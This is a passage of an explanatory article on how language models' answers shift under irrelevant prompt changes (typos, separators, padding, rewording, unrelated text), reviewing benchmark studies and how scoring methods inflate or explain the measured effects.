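# Brittleness to irrelevant input changes in language models, and why training and validation data miss it

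## What an irrelevant change is, and how it differs from chance variation

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt by continuing the text one piece at a time. Brittleness is the tendency of a model's answers to change when the prompt changes in a way that does not affect the correct answer, such as a typo or an extra space. Many papers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters to anyone who relies on a model, because people phrase the same question in many ways, and to anyone who compares models, because a test score usually comes from only one phrasing.

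The following question is an illustration and does not come from any study.

| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which planet is closest to the Sun? A) Venus B) Mercury C) Mars D) Earth |
| One typo | Which plnaet is closest to the Sun? A) Venus B) Mercury C) Mars D) Earth |
| Different option labels | Which planet is closest to the Sun? 1) Venus 2) Mercury 3) Mars 4) Earth |

A steady model picks Mercury every time, replying "B" to the first two variants and "2" to the third. A flip is a change between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, such as picking Mercury for the clean variant and Venus for the one with the typo.

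A model that picks Venus all three times is wrong, but it is not brittle. Invariance means giving the same answer to every variant of a prompt, whether or not that answer is right. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to measure invariance separately from correctness: two sets of answers can each be 50% correct and still differ on every question. Equal scores on two variants of a test therefore don't show that the answers stayed the same.

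### From prompt to answer

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, whole words or fragments of words. A common word such as "planet" is usually one token, while "plnaet" usually breaks into several. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives the correct letter, "B", a probability of 0.9 after the clean question and 0.6 after the question with the typo.

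The answer the user sees depends on how the software picks a token from those probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so both variants get "B" and the typo has no visible effect. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "B" comes up about 90% of the time for the clean variant and about 60% for the one with the typo. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the choice is greedy. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) set it to zero for all 23 models they tested, to minimize the effect of chance on their comparisons.

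A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from the humanities to the sciences.

Developers use training data to adjust the model, validation data to choose between versions of it, and test data to make the final measurement. Validation and test data are called held-out data because developers keep them out of training, but they usually come from the same source as the training data.

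### Defining irrelevance by the task

Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the question. A change is irrelevant if it meets two conditions used in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models on altered benchmarks. The expected correct answer must stay the same, and the prompt must still contain the information a solver needs to reach it. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is the content of the correct option rather than its letter, so if the answer is Mercury, moving it from option B to option D doesn't change the answer.

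This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. Romanou and colleagues note that a model may tokenize two variants completely differently, so it receives quite different inputs. They still count the change as irrelevant because a user expects the same answer to both.

Some small edits change a question's meaning and so are not irrelevant. Deleting "the" from the planet question leaves its meaning intact, but deleting "to" from "the price rose to 20 dollars" turns a final price into an increase. Romanou and colleagues checked for such changes in the four kinds of edit most likely to cause them: typos, deleted stopwords (short function words such as "of" and "the"), merged words and split words. An LLM judge, a language model that grades text in place of a person, examined 2,400 altered questions and found five that the edit had damaged, for example by splitting "greater than"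 or by deleting "of" or "to" from a relation between quantities. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them in 94% of cases.

Five cases in 2,400 is about 0.2%, far too few to explain accuracy drops of several points. But all five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. Each pairing of benchmark and edit contributed 100 questions, so the rate across those pairings was at least 1.25%. The overall figure is a little too low for a single benchmark with a lot of arithmetic or logic.

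It is harder to judge whether a rewording is irrelevant. Kostić and colleagues show an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow in two altered forms. One moves the idea to the front of the sentence and Maslow to the end. This shifts the emphasis but leaves the facts and the options intact, so the change is irrelevant. The other replaces words with synonyms, and the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", becomes "Ladder of necessities". Option D is still correct, but "hierarchy of needs" is the established name of Maslow's theory, so a student who learned the theory by that name now faces a harder question. The term changed even though Kostić and colleagues had instructed the rewriting model to preserve specialist terms. Some of the accuracy that models lose under synonym substitution may therefore reflect added difficulty rather than brittleness.

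Negating a question is a relevant change, because it normally reverses the correct reply. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which examines whether models can help courts establish the ordinary meaning of words, tested 15 models on 138 scenarios, using nine variants of the question for each. In all but 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and scenario, the model gave both possible judgments across the nine variants. But the variants included both reversing the order of the options, which is irrelevant, and adding a negation, which requires a different reply to express the same judgment. So the total can't be used as a count of failures under irrelevant changes alone.

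### Five kinds of irrelevant change

Papers group these changes in different ways and often call them perturbations. Five kinds cover nearly all the evidence.

| Kind | What changes | Example with the planet question |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Separators, capitals, line breaks, option labels | "1)" in place of "A)" |
| Spelling and spacing | Typos, merged or split words, extra spaces | "plnaet" |
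| Wording | Synonyms, different sentence structure | "Which planet orbits nearest to the Sun?" |
| Order | The sequence of the options, or of worked examples in the prompt | Mercury as the last option |
| Added unrelated text | Sentences with no bearing on the question | "My sister collects stamps." before the question |

The borders between types of change are partly conventional. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, use the term "prompt padding" for wrapping the whole prompt in runs of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. That belongs under format, while extra spaces between words belong under spacing. They also add personas and emotional phrases to prompts, which belong under added text.

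### When the prompt does not change at all

A model that samples its replies can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed answer after a typo is weak evidence that the typo caused the change.

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues measured how common this is in *Unstable Intelligence* (*Rutgers Business Review*, 2025). They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access marketing and management articles and asked ChatGPT whether each one was true or false. They scored a reply as correct if it matched the published finding. In mid-2024, they submitted each hypothesis ten times with exactly the same prompt to GPT-3.5, by then an old model. They repeated this in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini, a small, newer model.

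| Result over ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| All ten replies correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten replies wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some correct, some wrong (by subtraction) | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues stress that over a quarter of the hypotheses drew at least one wrong reply in 2025. About half of those hypotheses got the same wrong reply all ten times, which is a consistent error. A bias towards "true" probably explains many of these errors, since GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. Replies were inconsistent for the 13.2% of hypotheses in the last row, or roughly 95.

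The averages barely showed this variation. In 2025, accuracy stayed between 78% and 81% across the ten rounds, while individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The published distribution implies that two rounds picked at random would disagree on between 3% and 7% of the hypotheses. If the researchers had added a typo to the second round, a careless reader would have attributed this chance variation to the typo.

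Brittleness, then, is a shift in the probabilities themselves, and chance variation is a different draw from the same probabilities. Romanou and colleagues make the distinction exact by dividing the variance in a model's correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between variants of a question + variance between runs of a variant

The planet question shows how these shares can mislead. Each reply scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In a large sample, with half the replies to the clean variant (0.9 correct) and half to the one with the typo (0.6 correct), 75% are correct overall, so the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. None of it comes from differences between questions, because there is only one question. Variance between runs accounts for (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.165. The typo accounts for the remaining 0.0225, or 12% of the total, even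 though it lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points.

An experimenter who runs each variant once cannot separate the last two parts and will attribute both to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, arguing that variation between runs is negligible when decoding is close to greedy. They concede that some may remain, particularly in commercial models that they could reach only over the internet, and they present their estimates of prompt sensitivity as upper bounds. To show brittleness, an experimenter has to find more flips than the noise floor, which is the amount of change that appears when the identical prompt is run again.

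### Answers that stay the same when they should not

A program that always answers "B" is perfectly invariant as long as each answer option keeps its label, but it is useless. Real models can have a milder form of this problem.

The classic demonstration used an earlier generation of models, which classified text instead of writing replies. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) mainly tested RoBERTa, a model from 2019. One task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the second sentence was "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", and RoBERTa predicted that the first implied it, with a probability of 0.99. The researchers then sorted the words of the second sentence alphabetically, which left nonsense beginning "back certain distinctions imperative in is". RoBERTa made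 the same prediction with a probability of 0.97.

Across five datasets, RoBERTa kept its original label for 79% to 88% of inputs after random shuffling, while guessing would have matched that label a third or half of the time. Crowd workers, by contrast, did poorly on corrupted text. On 450 inputs corrupted in nine different ways, they chose the right relation between the sentences 35% of the time, close to chance, compared with 77% for intact inputs. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a model should tolerate small changes but recognize and reject large ones that destroy the meaning. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) describes a hypothetical unsystematic model that treats a shuffled sentence as if it were intact, and so responds to the words present, whatever their order.

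"Destroy" is arguably too strong a word, because the words alone, in any order, evidently carried most of the information the implication task required. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences, it still scored 84.6% on intact sentences in MNLI, one of the study's two datasets for that task, compared with 87.3% after normal training.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in written-out solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found that models could still extract the correct final answer in 62% to 90% of cases. When random words replaced the originals, the rate fell below 3%. So a model that gives the same answer after a shuffle is not always making a mistake.

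Newer models may be sensitive to word order. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models represent the same sentences internally. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases and 0.22 when one received scrambled words. These scores compare internal representations, so they don't show how the models would have answered.

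A cleaner test is to make a small edit that changes the correct answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models from that year altered versions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a public programming practice site. In one condition, they swapped a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs failed the tests for the original problem, so nearly half still solved the original problem instead of the altered one. Even 54% is a generous estimate of how often the models responded to the change, because it also counts programs that were simply broken.

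In another condition they deleted words step by step, and 85% of the programs still passed the original tests at the stage the paper calls 90% deletion. According to its method section, each step removes 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about a third of the text after ten steps. The models had probably memorized well-known problems, since the median pass rate under heavy deletion fell to 65% when a neutral placeholder replaced the descriptive function name.

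Newer models still make such errors on less familiar material. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 mechanics problems, each with a twin in which one altered value or assumption made a solution physically impossible. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible twin in 12 of 90 replies. They later retested four models from one provider, offering "flawed" as a possible verdict and asking the models to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

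## How far format, spelling and wording change the answers

In the October 2026 version of Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues apply 15 changes to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The other two require written solutions, to short programming tasks in HumanEval and to arithmetic word problems in GSM8K.

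| Group | Changes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted stopwords; merged words; split words; runs of extra spaces; spaces around punctuation | Typos: 50% chance per word. Merges and splits: 30% chance per word. Extra spaces: 10% chance after each character |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the whole prompt | Five characters at each end |
| Added text | A persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase | Once per prompt |
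| Paraphrase | New words; new sentence structure; free rewording | GPT-4o rewrites the question |

Some of these changes are large. The planet question has seven words, so on average three or four would contain a typo, compared with one in the previous section's example.

The meaning check described earlier, which 99.8% of judged cases passed, didn't cover every change. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues left padding out of the check because it doesn't change the words of the question. The check also didn't cover runs of extra spaces.

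### The cost to each model

The next table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the six multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. Each figure is the loss for the worst variant in its group, not the group's average.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
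| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

The number in an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, are the newest leading commercial models in the studies discussed in this section, and none of the figures cover models released in 2026.

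Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Size helped little. Qwen3 32B is eight times as large as Qwen3 4B, but its loss was less than two points smaller. Losses from padding varied much more across models, from under one point to more than 21. Paraphrase did little harm except to GPT-5, and all three kinds raised the average accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models, by 1.8 to 3.2 points.

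Each figure in the table is a maximum, so it overstates how much a typical change lowers performance. The breakdown below covers the word-level column for three of the models.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 | 7.49 |
| Deleted stopwords | 4.56 | 8.34 | 6.99 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 | 5.49 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 | 0.56 |
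| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 | 2.38 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 | −0.05 |

Claude's score fell by an average of 3.2 points across the six changes, and GPT-5's fell by 5.5. The drop also depends on the benchmark. On MMLU alone, typos lowered Claude's score by only about 2 points.

GPT-5's results are weaker evidence than Claude's. Ten different changes, from split words to an added persona to a free paraphrase, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Even spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1 to that change. Its clean score was also lower than that of Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model. Such similar losses from different changes suggest that something other than the wording contributed, perhaps that some runs handled or scored its replies differently. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate uncertainty,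 the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the loss must have been much larger on some benchmarks than on others. They also note that minimal reasoning understates what GPT-5 can do.

The effect of padding depended most on the character used. Five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 78.50% to 62.03%, while five spaces left it at 78.54%. Claude scored slightly higher with spaces or line breaks around the prompt than without them. A smaller set of runs on three benchmarks, with models from other developers, gave similar results. Padding lowered Mistral 8B's score by 17.7 points and Gemma 3 4B's by 16.6, but Phi-4-mini's by only 8.0.

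Making the same change more times in a prompt usually lowered accuracy further. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Large numbers of extra quotation marks caused sharper drops, while extra spaces and line breaks around the prompt made accuracy rise and fall only slightly.

On the two benchmarks with written solutions, Romanou and colleagues tested only Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Word-level changes cut their HumanEval scores from 47.56% to 1.83% for Llama and from 37.20% to 0.92% for Qwen, mostly because the models copied the altered words into their programs. When the prompt contained the split word "numbe r", for example, they wrote "numbe r" in the code, which then failed to run even where its logic was sound. This is a real failure, since a programmer would repair the name, but the models failed to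 clean up the input rather than to solve the problem.

Results on GSM8K were less consistent. Padding cut Qwen from 65.05% to 20.47% but Llama only from 53.75% to 49.23%, and adding a persona or an emotional phrase raised Llama to 65.58%. Such text contains no arithmetic, so the gain of almost 12 points is a reason to suspect that Llama could already produce correct answers that the test with the clean prompt failed to elicit or count.

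### Rankings, combined changes and written-out reasoning

A drop in accuracy matters less to someone choosing between models if every model drops by the same amount. Romanou and colleagues therefore ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change. A single change changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

That percentage counts any alteration, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of the size. For K models it is

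ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

where d is the number of places a model moves. Identical orders give 1 and fully reversed orders give −1. With six models, two neighbours trading places gives a sum of 2 and a correlation of 0.94. If the first model falls to fourth place and the three below it each move up one, the sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the correlation is 0.66.

When spaces were added around punctuation, the average correlation between the model rankings before and after the change was 0.91, which is little more disruption than swapping two adjacent models. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67 and padding with line breaks 0.63, about the same disruption as the top model falling to fourth place. Padding changes the rankings because it lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Rankings were steadier when the prompt contained worked examples, though padding with quotation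 marks or line breaks still reduced the correlation to 0.74.

Real messages often contain several irregularities at once. Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs to Qwen3 8B on MMLU, and some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the changes also mattered, and a second change rarely undid the harm from the first. These figures come from one model on one benchmark, and Qwen3 8B was among the models most sensitive to quotation marks, so a less sensitive model might lose much less accuracy.

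Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, might help because the model could restate a garbled question correctly before solving it. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted stopwords and runs of extra spaces.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
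| With chain-of-thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning made Claude more accurate overall. Across 83,870 questions, it corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right ones wrong. But it recovered only 0.41 points, about 15%, of the accuracy lost when prompts were altered. One likely reason is that the alterations also made the reasoning worse. GPT-5 rated the written steps about two points lower out of 100 when the prompt was altered. Correct answers tended to come with higher-rated reasoning, but this correlation can't show that worse reasoning caused the errors.

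### A single character between examples

Test prompts often include a few worked examples before the real question, to show the model what kind of reply is expected. A separator, usually a line break, goes between the examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, including commas, question marks and hash signs, and changed nothing else. They used MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge).

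The table shows the spread for each model, the difference in accuracy between its best and worst separator.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.31 | 5.81 | 29.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.05 | 2.56 | 39.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.37 | 10.49 | 16.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.49 | 1.80 | 5.08 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 78.59% on MMLU with "@" and 32.97% with "?", a spread of 45.63 points. Tests with FormatSpread, a method for comparing prompt formats, had already found a spread of up to 76 points in 2023.

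A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so adding variants can widen it but never narrow it. For GPT-4o, two unusually bad separators account for most of the spread. Without "?" and ":", which scored 48.89%, the lowest score is 61.00% and the spread shrinks to 17.6 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the spread comes from two unusually good separators. It scored 51.99% with a line break and 47.98% with "!", but no more than 43.68% with any of the other 28.

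Su and colleagues recommend the line break and "!" because both did well on the open-weight models, but "!" was the third-worst choice for GPT-4o.

They also report that a suitable separator can put any model in the lead, but their published MMLU scores support a narrower claim. When the three smaller models all receive the same separator, Qwen2.5 7B comes first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma 2 9B with the other five, which include the line break that most tests use. Llama 3.1 8B can lead only if its rivals receive a different and worse separator. Still, replacing the line break with a comma would move Qwen ahead of Gemma without changing any of the questions.

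As a remedy, Su and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that names the separator. This raised the average accuracy of all three models they tried it on, and Qwen2.5 7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU. But it didn't reliably reduce the spread in accuracy across separators. On MMLU, Qwen's spread fell from 23.5 to 15.7 points, while those of the two Llama models changed by no more than a point. On CommonsenseQA, the spread of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 40.0 to 17.9 points, but that of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 29.1 to 46.4.

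### Disagreement over rewording

Kostić and colleagues (February 2026) tested changes to the wording itself. They had a Llama model rewrite benchmark questions, once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure. The questions came from MMLU, SQuAD (1,000 questions whose answers the model has to find in a passage) and AMEGA (135 open-ended clinical questions, with each case scored out of 50). These are the average drops in score across the 23 models they tested.

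| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

New sentence structures had roughly the same effect in Brittlebench as in the study by Kostić and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B, which was tested in both, lost 0.88 points across six benchmarks in Brittlebench and 1.6 points on MMLU in the other study. The results for synonyms differ widely. The same model lost 9.3 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues, but only 0.83 in Brittlebench.

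The most likely explanation is that the teams rewrote different parts of the test items. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o paraphrased the question, and people rated the results. Kostić and colleagues had a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the whole item, including the answer options, and report no human check of the meaning. That is how "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities" in the example from the previous section. Their SQuAD results support this explanation. For SQuAD, they told the rewriting model to leave the correct answer in the passage unchanged, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than new sentence structures. The gap was large on the benchmark where the model could reword the correct answer.

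Brittlebench may also understate the effect of people rewording questions themselves. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase can make a question easier by turning unusual phrasing into more standard language.

Synonyms caused large losses on MMLU but hardly changed the order of the 23 models, which also fits the idea that they made the benchmark harder for every model. Kostić and colleagues measured the change in order with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. It was 0.98 for synonyms on MMLU, so two or three of the 253 pairs reversed. New sentence structures caused smaller losses on SQuAD and AMEGA, but τ there was 0.87, or about 16 reversed pairs. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a ranking will change.

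Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU. When words were replaced with synonyms, the correlation between model size and accuracy loss was 0.84. Much of this correlation may come from the smallest models, which had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.9 points, but it had scored 25.7% on the unchanged questions, about the same as guessing. Among more capable models, size made little difference. Qwen3 4B lost 9.7 points and Qwen3 235B lost 9.4. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

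*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Brittlebench. It found that models, including GPT-5, handled letter errors better than fluent changes such as a new style or sentence structure. The study covered six tasks, with about 100 altered items for each kind of change. People checked whether each item was still solvable and whether its correct answer had changed.

Three differences in design could explain the conflict. First, Otmakhova and colleagues made the smallest edits they could and discarded items that had changed too much, whereas Brittlebench misspells about half the words. Second, some of their edits, such as negation, are relevant to the answer, and negation was especially damaging. Third, their score is the percentage of items on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 10 answers in 100 become wrong and 8 others become right,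 accuracy falls by 2 points but this score is 18. Fluent rewording could therefore change many answers while barely lowering average accuracy.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) also reports that structure matters more than vocabulary, but its evidence is weak. The study tested five older models on 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions.

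| Share of valid responses | Original | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.23% | 96.12% | 94.20% |
| Llama 3 | 99.43% | 96.23% | 94.81% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.12% | 96.10% | 93.30% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.04% | 96.28% | 93.23% |
| BioBERT | 98.11% | 95.67% | 93.43% |

The study's conclusion calls these percentages accuracy, but its methods section defines them as the share of valid responses and states that a valid response may not be clinically correct. The other measures are text similarity to a reference answer and compliance with formatting instructions. Similarity is a poor test in medicine, as Alkaeed acknowledges, because adding or removing one "not" can reverse a diagnosis while leaving most of the text the same.

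Some of the rewording also changed the meaning. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The study includes one worrying example, in which a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original description but chose pulmonary edema, fluid in the lungs, after the sentences were restructured. A single case can't show how often that happens, and the losses of about five points in the table don't justify the claim that models "often break down" when the structure changes.

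### How much of the effect comes from scoring

All these experiments need a way to decide whether a reply is correct, and a rigid method can make a model look brittle when it isn't. Suppose a model answers the planet question with "It's Mercury", but the scoring program accepts only the letter "B" and marks this correct reply wrong. If the model then replies "B" to another variant of the question, the researcher sees a flip, although the model gave the same answer both times.

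Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported effect comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for a reply. For multiple-choice questions, they first used a common automatic method that ignores the model's written reply and takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability. This works badly if a template leads the model to begin with words such as "The correct answer", because the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be a poor guide to the answer the model would go on to write. They then let the models reply freely and had an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each reply with the correct answer.

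With the automatic method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between templates. Rankings also varied less between templates. The next table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Automatic scoring | LLM judge |
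|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the automatic scorer could already recognize equivalent expressions, and using the judge made almost no difference (0.96 with either method). This suggests that the problem is rigid matching rather than automatic scoring in general. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge, so the finding there doesn't depend on a single judge.

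Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for templates and average scores, but it doesn't cover typos, deleted words or extra spaces, because they didn't alter the questions themselves. Some sensitivity to templates also remains. With only four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so the remaining correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond means substantial reordering.

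Their human labels show the remainder more directly because they remove the scoring program from the comparison. For each benchmark, annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The next table gives the share of questions the model got right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
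| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence of stability, but on the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling explains little of this. Difficulty probably explains some of it, since on a hard question a model may give two options nearly equal probability, and a small change to the prompt can then switch its answer. But Gemma's answers on GPQA Diamond weren't simply random guesses. They were either all right or all wrong across the 12 attempts on 52% of questions, compared with about 3% expected from guessing among four options.

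The scoring objection applies to the other studies to different degrees. It applies strongly to the separator results, because Su and colleagues used answer probabilities to score the open-weight models. GPT-4o doesn't expose the probabilities they needed, so they extracted its answers from the text with a pattern, which they had to write themselves because the standard one didn't work on the replies. Some of the 45.63-point spread may come from replies that the new pattern missed too. They didn't repeat the test with a judge, so we don't know how much.

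Brittlebench's padding results show signs of the same problem. Models had to put their chosen letter inside a marked answer field, and the scoring read only that field. When the prompt included worked examples and was wrapped in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Guessing a letter every time would score about 25% on four-option questions, so the lower score suggests that many replies contained no readable answer. That is still a failure if another program has to read the reply, but it doesn't show that the quotation marks made the model lose knowledge.

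With synonyms in the SQuAD text, the 23 models lost points on average under both strict and lenient scoring of the same replies. The average loss was 4.2 points when only an exact match counted, 3.4 when partial word overlap earned credit, and 1.8 on a measure of similar meaning. These losses aren't strictly comparable, since a measure that gives partial credit naturally moves less.

The chain-of-thought experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 is the best check on typos and spacing, because Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they couldn't extract an answer. Without chain-of-thought, the three typo and spacing changes still lowered Claude's score by 2.79 points, because its readable answers were wrong more often. In the main results, the same changes lowered its score by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable replies may account for only part of the difference, because the main results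 give each benchmark equal weight, while the chain-of-thought analysis pools all the questions.

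## How unrelated text flips single answers while the average holds

Typos, separators and rewordings alter the question or its layout, whereas adding unrelated text leaves the question intact. In an early test, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence before the final question in each of 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks for Jessica's age. The inserted sentence compares Claire's father's age with Jessica's twenty years ago, which doesn't affect the answer, 24.

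Codex, an OpenAI model of that period, solved 95 of the 100 original problems when the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 72.4% on the altered versions. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was about something else (80.7%).

Shi and colleagues also measured worst-case accuracy, the share of problems that Codex solved in every altered version. It was 6%. This is a harsh standard, because each problem had about 40 altered versions. A model that answered 97% of the versions correctly, with randomly scattered errors, would solve all 40 for only about 30% of problems. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its ordinary accuracy to 77.8% and its worst-case accuracy to 15%. Taking the majority answer from 20 sampled solutions raised them to 88.1% and 30%.

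Two years later, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that irrelevant content still disrupted both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic in newer models. But the 2023 experiment could show little except harm. Shi and colleagues had kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods already solved, so an added sentence could rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one.

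### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured gains as well as losses. To get text with no information, they generated random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", and discarded any common enough in English to count as words. They built ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from these strings and placed one text before the question as a separate message.

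Zhang and colleagues took 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA Diamond. Eight models answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and turned reasoning off, or down to the lowest setting where a model didn't allow that. An LLM judge graded the replies, so rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain the results.

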